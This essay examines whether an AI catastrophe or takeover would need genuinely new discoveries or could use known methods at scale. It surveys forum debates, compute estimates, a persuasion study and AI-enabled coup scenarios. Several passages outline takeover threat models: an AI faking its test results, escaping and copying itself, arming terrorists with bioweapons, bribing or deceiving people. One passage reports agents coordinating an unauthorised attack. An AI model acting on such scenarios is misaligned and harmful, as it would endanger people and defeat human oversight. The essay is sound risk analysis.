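# Whether Dangerous AI Capability Requires Genuine Novel Discovery

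## The discovery test and the inference from it to safety

Large language models are AI systems that learn to predict text by training on a large body of human writing, and people now use them to write, program and do research. Some critics say these systems have discovered little or nothing new, and so doubt that they are dangerous. This reasoning assumes that an AI system could not start a pandemic or seize power without first discovering something new. If existing methods are enough, an AI system could do great harm without discovering anything.

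In this dispute, a *novel discovery* is a result, method or concept that nobody had before and that routine use of existing knowledge cannot produce. *Recombination* means combining known facts, methods or tools to do something, even something nobody has done before. The *discovery test* is the proposal to judge whether an AI system is generally intelligent by whether it makes novel discoveries.

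### Patel's question

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews scientists and executives on his podcast, did much to popularize the test. In *Questions about the Future of AI* (April 2025), he asked why models that had memorized nearly every known fact had not, as far as he knew, made a single new discovery. He had put the question to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, more than a year before. An earlier wording used a medical example, in which a moderately intelligent person who had memorized that much would notice that two different things cause the same symptom and see a cure in the connection. The economist Tyler Cowen answered that version in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (February 2025). He recalled his 2023 quip that the models probably had made discoveries and nobody had asked them for any, but he was now less sure.

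Patel rejected two of the answers people offered him. The essayist Scott Alexander pointed out that humans miss obvious connections too. Many people never notice that "vacation" comes from vacating the cities. Alexander argued that a mind makes such a link only when it attends to both ideas at once, and that there are far too many pairs to try them all. Patel agreed that humans have this limit. But they have still found many links between distant fields while knowing far less than the models, and he could find no case of a model finding one.

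The other answer came from a correspondent named Eric Schmidt (not the former head of Google), who doubted that the published record still held easy discoveries that well-read people had missed. Patel replied that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of facts, so a thousand facts make about half a million pairs and a million facts make about five hundred billion. He found it implausible that humans had exhausted them. But the number of pairs doesn't show how many are worth finding, which was Schmidt's point. Patel's own tentative guess was that creativity and efficient learning are nearly the same thing, and that models are short of both, since they need orders of magnitude more data than people to learn a comparable skill.

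He also saw that the puzzle supports two opposite conclusions. A skeptic can argue that a system that achieves so little despite such advantages is not artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with roughly human ability across most mental work. Someone more worried can argue that the advantages are real but not yet used, so a system that did reach AGI would quickly dominate.

### Wyeth, Demski and the chemist

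Two months before Patel's essay, *My model of what is going on with LLMs* (Wyeth, 2025) turned the same observation into an explicit test. Cole Wyeth, who studies the mathematical theory of ideal agents, posted it on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk has long been discussed. He argued that language models had never done anything important, had proved no theorem that anyone cared about, and had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". He called this a crux, meaning that his whole forecast depended on it. When a reader asked what he would think if a model became the main contributor to a paper in theoretical physics or pure mathematics, he answered that a correct and reasonably interesting paper would "completely change my mind".

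Abram Demski, another researcher on the forum, replied with a secondhand story. A chemist could not get one step of a synthesis to work and found no help online. A language model gave him a plausible causal explanation of the problem and suggested a change to the setup, which worked. The idea seemed so ordinary that the chemist assumed the model had picked it up somewhere, but when he searched again using the details, he found nobody discussing it. Demski drew what he called a weak conclusion, that language models had produced more than zero novel scientific insights, and asked readers to confirm the rumor or supply better cases.

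Wyeth expected no cases to turn up, because he thought that models could solve unseen problems by standard methods but could not do novel research. Demski thought it plausible, though not certain, that real cases existed, because a model pieces together a picture of the world from scattered text, and that picture may contain things that no single text states. He cited an experiment in which researchers trained a model only on distances between an unnamed city and other known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris. Demski conceded that this case was artificial, because people already knew the answer.

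The chemist's story is hearsay, and even if true, it could only disprove the claim of "zero", not show that models have useful new ideas at any steady rate. It also raises the question of what counts as an insight. Wyeth's standard was "conceptual knowledge production". He wrote that finding bugs in private code did not meet it, but that proving any open conjecture would, provided nobody had constructed the conjecture for that purpose.

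Models have since contributed new results in many fields, including on open problems in mathematics. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, records these results in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026).

### The inference in steps

The reassuring argument, written out, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Current AI systems do not make novel discoveries.
2. An AI system could bring about a catastrophe only by making a novel discovery.
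3. So current AI systems cannot bring about a catastrophe.

The argument is valid, but premise 1 alone doesn't support any conclusion about danger, because it only describes what the systems have done. People who use the argument tend to focus on premise 1 and leave premise 2 unstated. Premise 2 is a claim about weapons, software and political power, and it would be true or false even if nobody had ever built a language model.

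Because the premises are independent, a person can accept one and reject the other. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, an online essay on the course of AI, predicts that enlarging language models will never produce an AGI, so it agrees with the skeptics on premise 1 or something close to it. But on whether such a system could still kill everyone, it says, "I don't know that defeating humanity requires doing anything innovative." It suggests that familiar kinds of planning and skill might be enough if billions of copies used them at superhuman speed. Patel also separates the two questions. In the essay where he complains about missing discoveries, he suggests that AI systems might not need an overwhelming technological edge to overpower humanity, with the Spanish conquest of Mexico in mind.

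The opposite combination is equally coherent. Someone could believe that catastrophe requires a discovery and become alarmed because the first discoveries are arriving. On this view, the new results remove a safeguard but do not prove that disaster is near, because under premise 2 discovery is necessary, but a catastrophe may also require other things.

The results METR has collected refute premise 1 as stated if "discovery" is used loosely, but they don't settle the matter. METR counts any advance in public knowledge as a discovery, including a rewrite that makes an algorithm more efficient, and a skeptic who has Darwin or Einstein in mind can deny that this qualifies. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) predicted years of argument over whether any given result counts. The commentary explains that scientific discovery is an appealing test of intelligence because a laboratory can confirm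 a prediction that was nowhere in the training data, whereas a model may have seen the questions of a standard exam in training, and judgments of art are subjective. But researchers judge what is "novel" and "useful" partly by taste and fashion.

The new results are also uneven. In METR's data, the discovery of software vulnerabilities has accelerated sharply and progress in mathematics somewhat, while progress in algorithms shows no clear change in public results, though AI companies may be keeping some findings private. A skeptic can therefore narrow premise 1 and hold that models make no discoveries of the kind that a weapon or a takeover would require. How reassuring that is depends on whether any such discovery is needed, which is the question of premise 2.

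### A missing step or a missing ability

People who connect discovery with danger mean different things by it. Suppose a couple is considering a wedding cook who has read every cookbook but has never invented a dish. The bride's aunt advises against hiring her because the couple wants a dessert that is in no cookbook, so somebody will have to invent it. The groom's brother doesn't know about the dessert, but he also advises against hiring her. He thinks anyone who has read so much without coming up with anything of her own will be lost if the oven breaks down before dinner.

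The aunt's objection corresponds to the *path reading* of premise 2, on which the route to catastrophe includes a step that only a novel discovery can supply. The brother's corresponds to the *sign reading*, on which failure to make discoveries shows a lack of the general ability that any catastrophe would require, even one that used nothing new. The sign reading is a different argument for the skeptic's conclusion, since it treats discovery as evidence of that ability rather than as part of causing the catastrophe.

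The aunt objects to the unheard-of dessert, while the brother worries about whether the cook can cope when something goes wrong. If the couple settles for apple pie, only the brother still has reason to object. If the cook has already managed three other weddings with broken ovens, the brother should drop his objection, but the aunt can keep hers as long as the couple still wants the unheard-of dessert.

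For AI too, different evidence bears on the two readings. Past attacks that used only textbook methods are evidence against the path reading. A defender of the sign reading can accept that evidence, because the attackers were people, with the general ability he thinks models lack. Tests in which a model overcomes obstacles that are new to it count against the sign reading, but they don't show whether some particular weapon depends on an idea nobody has had yet.

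New results by AI systems also affect the two readings differently. They directly undermine the sign reading, which takes the absence of such results as evidence that the systems lack general ability. They affect the path reading only if they are relevant to causing a catastrophe, and a theorem in algebra is not a step towards making a pathogen. The rate of success matters too. One success after a thousand failures is poor evidence of general ability, but if a catastrophe needed one particular discovery, that success might provide it.

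Wyeth treats failure on the discovery test as a sign that models lack some ability. A commenter called AnthonyC objected that almost all humans fail the test too, and that it is odd to demand of a machine what most people never do. Wyeth answered that the failure is more surprising in a system that knows far more than any human, and that it indicates "some kind of cognitive function qualitatively missing". He added that models also could not manage a week-long or month-long project that a mediocre employee could. This second argument is about ordinary work, so whether it is right does not depend on whether a model has ever discovered anything.

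François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles to test AI systems on unfamiliar problems, held an even stronger view, according to *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*. He argued that language models only appear to reason, by matching new problems to the many they have already seen, and that even much larger models would never be able to do the work of AI researchers.

In late 2025, Wyeth still saw no very convincing original insights from language models, but he thought the writing was on the wall because reasoning models had improved more than he expected. Later, after he lost a bet on AI progress because of a score by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, he wrote that he now considered very short timelines to advanced AI more likely than not. Discovery had been his crux, yet he changed much of his view of what the systems could do while he still thought they had not passed that test. This is one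 person's judgment, but it counts a little against treating discovery as the one reliable sign of general ability.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Premise 2 also needs a fixed sense of "catastrophe", and the debate concerns three routes to one. On the weapons route, people with AI help, or AI systems acting alone, make or use biological, chemical or cyber weapons. On the self-improvement route, AI systems speed up AI research, including research on their own successors, until human oversight can't keep up. On the takeover route, AI systems or their users gain power over everyone else by force, by deceit or through positions that people have given them.

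OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the dangers the company tests its models for, gives a usable lower bound for harm. It defines *severe harm* as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic loss. *Takeover* means that AI systems, or a small group using them, gain control of a state or of the world against the will of those who hold it. A takeover could happen with few deaths, so it is a different kind of outcome and not just the top of a casualty scale.

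Whether discovery is necessary may well depend on which of these outcomes is in question. At the lower end, OpenAI worries about a model that helps people with only basic training create *known* biological or chemical threats, which involves no discovery. The company restricts its closest tracking to "net new" outcomes, by which it means outcomes that older tools could not have produced at that scale, at that cost or for those attackers. An attack with a known poison would therefore qualify if that kind of attacker could not have carried it out with older tools.

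A pandemic is a harder case, because OpenAI associates millions of deaths with the spread of the ability to create a novel threat as severe as the agents in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's highest-risk class. But even a model that could not create a novel threat would reach the same danger level in the company's scheme if it could engineer a threat already on the regulated lists from start to finish without human help.

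Loss of human control has no precedent in AI, so there is no known method to copy, and the argument that a discovery is necessary looks stronger there than it does for poison. But people have seized states from one another for thousands of years, and an AI system could study how they did it.

So a careful skeptic might accept premise 2 for takeover, doubt it for a pandemic and reject it for an attack that kills a few thousand. But the skeptic cannot validly argue for the premise in one sense and draw the conclusion in another. For example, a proof that nobody can take over the world without a discovery would not rule out an attack with a nerve agent whose chemistry was published decades ago.

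## The case that catastrophe requires real discovery

Both people who expect advanced AI to kill everyone and people who find such scenarios far-fetched have supplied arguments for premise 2. The first group tends to picture the dangerous system as a brilliant scientist, while the second takes comfort from how much new science the scenarios seem to need. Hardly anyone in either group defends the premise outright, so readers have to work out how much of it these arguments support.

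### Science as the dangerous ability

*Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes of Training* (Barnett and Gillen, 2024) asks what would happen if an AI system could do science on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. Barnett and Gillen wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

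They call these tasks "hard" in a special sense. Very few possible sequences of actions would succeed, and nobody can write out a successful one in advance. Someone who wants a cure for cancer can describe the result but can't list the steps. A hard task also takes a wide range of skills and presents obstacles that the system's training didn't cover. For example, someone designing a fusion rocket may find that the steel fails its tests and have to renegotiate with the supplier or find another.

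Hard scientific research involves far too many possible obstacles for a developer to give a system a ready answer to each, and some will be of kinds that nobody foresaw. It takes less computation for the system to keep track of the desired result and work out a way around each obstacle when it appears. Barnett and Gillen infer that any system able to do hard science will behave as though it is pursuing outcomes. A system that has overcome a hundred obstacles can probably overcome another of roughly the same kind, including one that people put there to restrain it.

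They also define this kind of goal mathematically. Let *a* stand for the system's early actions, *s* for the later state of the world, and *g* for whether the system achieved its goal. The goal concerns outcomes if

I(*a*; *g* | *s*) ≤ ε,

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another, and ε is a small number. Once an observer knows how the world turned out, learning what the system did reveals almost nothing more about whether it succeeded. A cure for cancer fits this definition. "Always act kindly" doesn't, because an observer has to look at the actions themselves to judge it.

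Companies train AI systems by adjusting them according to their behavior, but many different goals would produce the same good behavior during training. So Barnett and Gillen expect a system capable of hard science to end up with goals that nobody intended, and to treat people who get in its way as obstacles.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at the same institute, made a related argument in 2023 that doesn't depend on what the system is like inside. He asks readers to imagine drawing a plan at random from all possible written plans, with shorter plans more likely to come up. They know only that the plan would succeed in inventing a fast whole-brain emulation (a working copy of a human brain in software). Bensinger thinks carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone. The invention is so difficult that a successful plan would usually involve acquiring knowledge and technology with many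 other dangerous uses. The plan would also be more likely to work if it included seizing resources and getting rid of anyone who might interfere.

One objection is that AI systems learn from human writing instead of drawing their plans at random, so their plans may be much more like human ones. Bensinger replies that a system can become very good at imitating people without working the way people do. The thought experiment can't settle this disagreement, because the answer depends on what training produces.

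### Sufficient or necessary

Neither argument implies that discovery is necessary for catastrophe. Barnett and Gillen write that the abilities their hard tasks demand are "sufficient to cause catastrophe if the AI is misaligned", meaning if its goals differ from those its makers intended. That doesn't make those abilities necessary, and an AI system that could never run a Manhattan Project might still be able to do enormous harm. Bensinger also endorses the view that many different paths lead to disaster, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that all of them require a discovery.

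A skeptic can get closer to premise 2 by adding that taking over the world is itself a hard task in Barnett and Gillen's sense. People would resist, and as they point out, opponents look for the strategies a system has least experience with. A system that can't do hard tasks would then be unable to take over. Barnett and Gillen also offer the skeptic some support. They say in a footnote that AI systems can easily be both safe and capable of simpler jobs, such as writing fairly simple code. They also observed that models such as GPT-4 often stopped behaving in a goal-directed way when they met unfamiliar obstacles. The online essay *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* similarly suggests that if the evidence shows language models won't kill everyone, it does so by showing that they aren't the human-like kind of system that the worry was about.

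But this argument supports only the sign reading, because the ability the system is supposed to lack is coping with the unfamiliar. Barnett and Gillen count a task as novel if it requires things the system didn't learn in its original training. That is a much lower bar than producing a result nobody had before. A rocket designer who changes steel suppliers may have solved a novel problem in their sense without discovering anything.

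Novel science is central to Barnett and Gillen's argument, but the takeover story they sketch doesn't clearly need it either. In the story, an AI gains control of its data center and fakes its test results so that nobody worries. It finds security flaws, escapes and copies itself to data centers around the world. Then it helps terrorist groups make biological weapons, which they release at the same time. Barnett and Gillen expect an escaped system to research how to improve itself, which might require a discovery, but one of the easy improvements they list is making more copies. They also warn that any such story is too specific to be accurate, so theirs can't show that discovery is unnecessary. It shows only that they could describe a catastrophe without making an invention central to it.

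### Ricón's complaint about takeover stories

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, described what he called a lower bound on how a powerful AI could kill everyone. The AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, and persuades or bribes someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a microscopic factory, which builds bacteria-like machines that spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's blood and all strike at once. Nobody knows how to build such a factory, so if every route to catastrophe were like this one, the path reading would be correct.

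José Luis Ricón complained about stories of this kind in Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail* (2022). He had looked for detailed accounts of how an AI would defeat humanity and found few. Authors often just pointed to advanced nanotechnology, an AI that rapidly redesigns itself, or an ability to talk anyone into anything. He thought many people dismiss AI risk because these things sound like science fiction.

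He had specific doubts about them too. Advertisers and salespeople have had strong incentives to find powerful ways of influencing people, and he argued that a field that has gone a long time without a breakthrough will probably continue without one. He offered $50 for any manipulation technique that surprised him. He also suspected that the laws of physics rule out more new machines than anyone can prove impossible, and he noted that engineers still have to test airplanes and rockets even though they understand all the parts.

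Two of the skeptics Ricón discusses say that discovery requires experiments. The blogger Curtis Yarvin argued that an AI couldn't design a killer robot just by thinking, so it would need somewhere to test them. The technology writer Kevin Kelly made the same point about medicine, where reading can't reveal how cells age unless somebody does the experiments. If a catastrophe would require a discovery, these arguments make that more reassuring, because the discovery would need laboratories, time and staff who might notice what was going on. Ricón accepted that an AI would have to experiment, but he thought it could get money through online crime, rent laboratories and hire people under a false identity, and perhaps stay hidden until it was too late.

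Ricón himself rejects premise 2. For the sake of argument, he assumes that no remaining discovery would greatly empower an AI, that it can't redesign itself into something much better, and that it is no more persuasive than the best human con artist. He also gives it the goal of making the Earth uninhabitable. The AI still has speed, memory and skill at planning, and he concludes that "there's plenty of risk just with these". His complaint is about how people have argued for the danger, so a skeptic who quotes it in support of premise 2 misreads his essay.

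Ricón concedes one point that helps the skeptic. Without nanotechnology, he writes, an AI would need either human cooperation or a good number of general-purpose robots to gain any meaningful advantage, and he wasn't sure that anyone could develop great robots without trial and error and experts on the spot. An AI that wanted to outlive humanity would have to keep its own power and hardware running afterwards. Robots that could do this work may be the most plausible example of an invention that catastrophe would require. But they might need only years of ordinary engineering, which companies have their own reasons to do. And the AI in Ricón's thought experiment, which wants to end life on Earth, might not care whether it survived.

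Some people who think about AI risk lean towards premise 2 for human extinction but reject it for smaller catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic. One argument for it is that nearly all serious intellectual work involves new concepts, so anything as difficult as a takeover must involve them too. But if "new" covers most of what an engineer or lawyer thinks of in an ordinary week, then AI systems that complete long programming projects are probably producing new concepts as well, which would make premise 1 false. If "new" covers only ideas like relativity, premise 1 is easier to defend, but it's no longer obvious that a takeover requires such ideas.

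Wyeth's later position is a warning to skeptics who rely on the sign reading. By late 2025 he had concluded that AI companies could reliably turn money into more capable models using existing methods. He still thought models were worst at long series of decisions, such as those in a Pokémon game, but he suspected this might not last. He also wrote that optimism had perhaps corrupted his reasoning by keeping him from seeing the companies as competent adversaries who could overcome the obstacles he was counting on. After losing his bet, he decided to move to research that would produce results sooner.

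### Surviving every known method

A more general argument for premise 2 doesn't depend on any particular takeover story. Governments, armies and companies have already faced the known methods of attack. Spies have stolen their secrets, criminals have extorted money from them, and rivals have tried to conquer them. Civilization has survived, so its defenses must be good enough against these methods. An AI would therefore need a method that civilization has never faced to defeat it.

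Yarvin argues that the most useful patterns in the world are also the simplest, and that human intelligence has already found most of them. If so, a much cleverer attacker using the same methods would do only slightly better. Ricón largely agrees that extra intelligence helps less and less, and notes that even the best trading firms seem to earn their huge returns only on fairly small funds. If there were an easy way to become vastly rich or powerful by known means, somebody would probably have used it by now.

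The argument applies only to civilization as a whole, and particular institutions have often fallen to known methods. Hitler gained control of Germany by making speeches and building a small political party. Ricón points out that this also depended on luck and on German anger after the First World War, so another person couldn't simply have repeated it. Still, a state can fall or thousands of people can die while civilization survives, and the argument gives no reason to think those outcomes are unlikely.

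A threat can be unfamiliar without requiring a novel discovery. An attacker that never slept and ran as a million copies would be new to every institution, even if it used only methods from old textbooks.

But suppose the attackers stay much as they are. Survival is then good evidence of strong defenses only if many skilled and determined people have tried to break them. If each serious attempt had a one in five chance of success, the chance of surviving three attempts would still be about even (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), so surviving three would show very little. The chance of surviving three hundred would be practically zero, so a record that long would show that the defenses were good.

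Fairly good defenses can also look perfect when there are few attackers. If each attempt had a one in a hundred chance of success, there would be a 97% chance that three attempts all failed, but only about a 5% chance that three hundred did. These figures assume that attempts are independent and defenders never improve. In practice defenders would learn, which would be a particular problem for an attacker who learned nothing new.

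Few people seem to have made a serious attempt at building pandemic weapons. The genetic sequences of some dangerous pathogens are online, and in 2015 a group convened by the World Health Organization concluded that it would always be possible to recreate smallpox. The virologist David Evans then helped confirm this by rebuilding horsepox, a related virus, from DNA that his team had ordered. The work cost about $100,000 and, by the account Ricón quotes, "did not require exceptional biochemical knowledge or skills". Nobody has yet attacked people with a rebuilt smallpox virus. Part of the reason may be that DNA companies screen orders and refuse to make smallpox sequences, which is a real defense. But if hardly anyone with the necessary skill has wanted to do it, we can't tell from the absence of attacks how well the screening works.

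Attackers try to break into computer systems all the time and often succeed. In 2017 hackers broke into the credit company Equifax and reached the personal data of 147 million people, and the company took more than two months to notice. In 2021 the operator of an American oil pipeline paid about $5 million to get running again after an attack. Society survived these attacks partly because the attackers wanted data or money, and a criminal who lives on ransoms has no reason to destroy the economy that pays them. Operators also generally keep the controls of nuclear power stations off the internet, which gives some real protection. But the Stuxnet malware still got into an Iranian nuclear facility that was cut off in this way, probably on a USB drive, and wrecked equipment there.

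The argument from survival is strongest for conquest of the whole world. Ambitious rulers with large armies have tried to expand for thousands of years, and none has ruled everyone, though not for lack of skill or determination. But they all depended on soldiers and officials who could desert or refuse orders, and they faced rivals with the same human limits. If governments gave AI systems unsupervised control of weapons, factories and laboratories, those systems might be able to kill billions by familiar means. An AI with no internet connection and no control over any machinery would need something new to do the same. So whether a takeover requires a discovery depends partly on how much control people have already given to AI.

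## The case that known methods, used fast and at scale, are enough

Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, argued in 2022 that AI systems could overpower humanity without being any cleverer than people, mostly because there would be so many of them. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, he sets aside the usual story in which a superintelligent machine invents irresistible weapons. He instead assumes an AI that can do more or less anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. He also assumes, without yet arguing for it, that many such AIs want to overthrow humanity and will work together.

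### Three hundred million copies

Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so a company that has just trained one could use the same amount of computation again to run a great many copies. Karnofsky took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computation a human-level AI might need. He assumed 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to train the system and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run one copy. Dividing the training figure by the running figure gives

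10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds.

A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so this comes to roughly 300 million years of work by one copy, or one year of work by 300 million copies. That many copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population, which Karnofsky put at about 5 billion. They would outnumber the American armed forces, including reserves, by more than a hundred to one. He expected the copies to earn money and rent more hardware, which could soon bring their number into the billions.

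This is a 2022 estimate for an AI that arrives around 2036, and Karnofsky chose its inputs from a wide range. He assumed that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. If each copy needed 10¹⁵ operations a second, the computing power used for the same training run could run only 30 million copies.

Training runs have so far been much smaller than Karnofsky assumed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation behind AI, estimated that the largest run it knew of, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. By his formula, that much computation could run about 160,000 copies for a year. Epoch AI also found that the largest runs were growing about fivefold a year, and at that pace they would reach 10³⁰ operations around 2030.

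But a company owns more hardware than one training run uses, and there are other ways to count digital workers. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* started from the roughly 19 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that OpenAI's GPT-5 was probably producing each day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours uses about 240,000 tokens, which would make GPT-5 equal to 80 million workers. On a set of software tasks, though, GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to match a person's working day, which lowers the number to between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two methods into an estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's hardware by the presumed computing power of a human brain, which is closer to what Karnofsky did, gave only about 100,000.

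So estimates for one company at one time differ by a factor of 800, depending on the method. The hardware has also grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI's computing power rose during 2025 from the equivalent of 386,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 1.7 million. An October 2026 report, summarized in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, estimates that the memory shipped worldwide through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once using the leading models, or billions using efficient open ones. Karnofsky's number no longer looks absurd for the world as a whole. But rival companies will own those chips, and he had in mind all-round remote workers, not agents that can do some of a worker's tasks.

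Models developed since 2022 often do better by using much more computation on each answer. If the first AI to match top experts works this way, it may be so expensive to run that only a few copies can exist at first.

Even if the arithmetic is right, it supports less than people sometimes claim. Karnofsky's AIs have the whole range of human mental ability, including a scientist's, so they would pass the discovery test. In his story, they also research weapons and more efficient computing once they have a safe base. He gives good reasons to doubt that a takeover requires *superhuman* science, but he doesn't describe a takeover by systems that can't do science at all. Someone who accepts the sign reading can agree with every number and still deny that 300 million copies of a system without general ability would be a threat.

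### Number, speed, breadth and coordination

AI systems could have four advantages over people without discovering anything: numbers, speed, breadth of expertise and ease of coordination. These make up for different shortages, though they are easy to lump together as "scale".

A large workforce can do many separate jobs at once, such as searching every program a government uses for security flaws. It helps much less when each step depends on the one before, or when workers duplicate each other's work. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) explains why this is a serious problem for research. Doubling both workers and materials can always double the output of goods, because the same process can be run twice. But if two research teams do the same work, the second set of results is mostly worthless. An attacker who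 uses known methods mostly avoids this problem, because a second drone is as useful as the first. Large numbers may therefore help more with familiar attacks than with inventing new ones.

A faster AI spends less time thinking through a plan, but it waits just as long for deliveries and replies. Dario Amodei expects a powerful model to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, in a passage quoted as the epigraph to *Counting AGIs*. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* forecasts that a leading company will run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. Suppose a plan takes people 100 days, with 60 spent thinking and writing and 40 spent waiting. At 50 times the speed, it would take 60/50 + 40 = 41.2 days, and no further increase in speed could bring it below 40. A 60-day job with no waiting, such as writing an exploit before the victim installs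 a patch, would take 1.2 days.

A single AI model with broad knowledge can replace a team of specialists. A conspiracy that needs a chemist, a programmer and someone who understands customs law has to recruit all three, and any of them might go to the police. One model has been trained on a wide range of writing in all these subjects. But that writing leaves out much tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing, because nobody wrote it down. Somebody also still has to do the laboratory work.

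Karnofsky assumes outright that AIs have an advantage in coordination. Human organizations put great effort into pay, supervision and trust, while copies of one model start with the same knowledge and perhaps the same aims. About 700 of OpenAI's agents have already joined forces without permission, in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face. But copies may not always take the same side, since one may be working for a bank and another for the police officers investigating it.

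Many people expect competing AIs to keep each other in check. Karnofsky replies that this balance won't help us if the AIs have more in common with each other than with us, and that "What matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans." He is right if the AIs combine, but if they don't, we can learn very little from that total about who would win.

### Persuasion without a new technique

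An AI without a body needs people to do things for it, much as the Spanish conquerors of Mexico needed local allies. Ricón doubted that any powerful new way of influencing people remained to be discovered. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems could be more persuasive than expert persuaders without a new method.

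The researchers ran four preregistered experiments in which 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the resulting opinions with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

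The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. Some were ordinary members of the public, but 87 were the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another 56 were elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also hired 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each.

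| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best of the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

As coaching, 43 of the debaters practiced against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and saw what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could have been due to chance.

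The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, both human and AI, those that made more claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate ones.

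The AI seems to have outperformed experts by providing more information, an approach that earlier research had already found effective. This is unusually direct evidence that speed can make a familiar method more effective than experts can make it.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, the AI increased donations by about 21 pence per person, and canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity increased them by about 7 pence.

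Most of the effect on opinions didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation decision.

The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers about topics in which they had little at stake. Persuading someone to think better of a housing policy is very different from persuading an officer to hand over weapons. On the other hand, a plotter may need cooperation for only an afternoon, and an AI can try again the next day. The researchers didn't test the effect of repeated conversations.

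### Coups with fewer people

The leader of a coup depends on soldiers and officials, who can refuse to take part. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this check by doing the work of these soldiers and officials. A small group that controls enough AI systems might therefore not need to persuade many people.

"AI-Enabled Coups" describes several ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of government could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal to him personally. The leaders of an AI company could build a hidden loyalty to themselves into systems that an army later uses. Or a few officials could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use its superhuman skill at strategy, hacking and weapons design to gain power over everyone else.

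Replacing soldiers and civil servants with AI is the clearest case of a takeover without discovery. A general planning a coup already knows which buildings to seize and whom to arrest, but he lacks enough people willing to do it. Machines that did those jobs no better than people would be enough, provided they obeyed. A takeover by a small group that keeps the best AI for itself may be different, since superhuman weapons design could well involve discoveries.

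The argument does depend on machines being in charge of a large part of the army, the police or the ministries before the coup begins. Even then, the people who fuel and repair those machines can still refuse to do so. A government could also preserve much of the old check by requiring its systems to obey the law and not any one person. But these obstacles are political and technical, and overcoming them would not require a new scientific idea.

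A commenter on a summary of *AI-enabled coups* added that a human coup of this kind could easily turn into an AI takeover. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power, and they couldn't easily use people to control those systems at the same time. If the systems had aims of their own, the coup would give them an excellent opportunity to take over.

### Without nanotechnology

Ricón conceded that an AI without nanotechnology would need either human cooperation or a good number of robots. One reply is that it could get that cooperation by familiar means. It could earn or steal money, break into computers and copy itself onto them. It could then get people to stop rival AI projects and release new diseases by hiring, bribing, deceiving or threatening them. People have done nearly all of these things before, though making a new disease might take a discovery.

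It is harder to explain how the AI would survive afterwards, since the electric grid would probably fail within days without people to maintain it. Suppose everyone on Earth has died, and one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann is running on a single chip, with a solar panel and two robots that it operates remotely. Solar panels can work for thirty years, and chips can reportedly last for decades. The robots could collect more chips and panels from empty houses to run more copies of the AI, and if one robot broke, the other could repair it. Eventually the AI could make new chips with electron beams, an existing method that is too slow to compete in today's economy but might be fast enough for an AI with decades to work.

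The solar panels don't need the grid, so the objection that the AI would lose power within weeks doesn't work against this version. Rebuilding industry would be very slow, but it doesn't seem to require any new scientific principles.

The weakness of this scenario is the technology it assumes the AI has at the start. Today's leading models run on many chips at once, and robots that can scavenge, build and repair each other don't exist yet. Fitting a mind like von Neumann's onto one chip might itself take a discovery about how to build AI. If people made that discovery first, the AI would be using known technology, but the scenario would still depend on someone having made the discovery.

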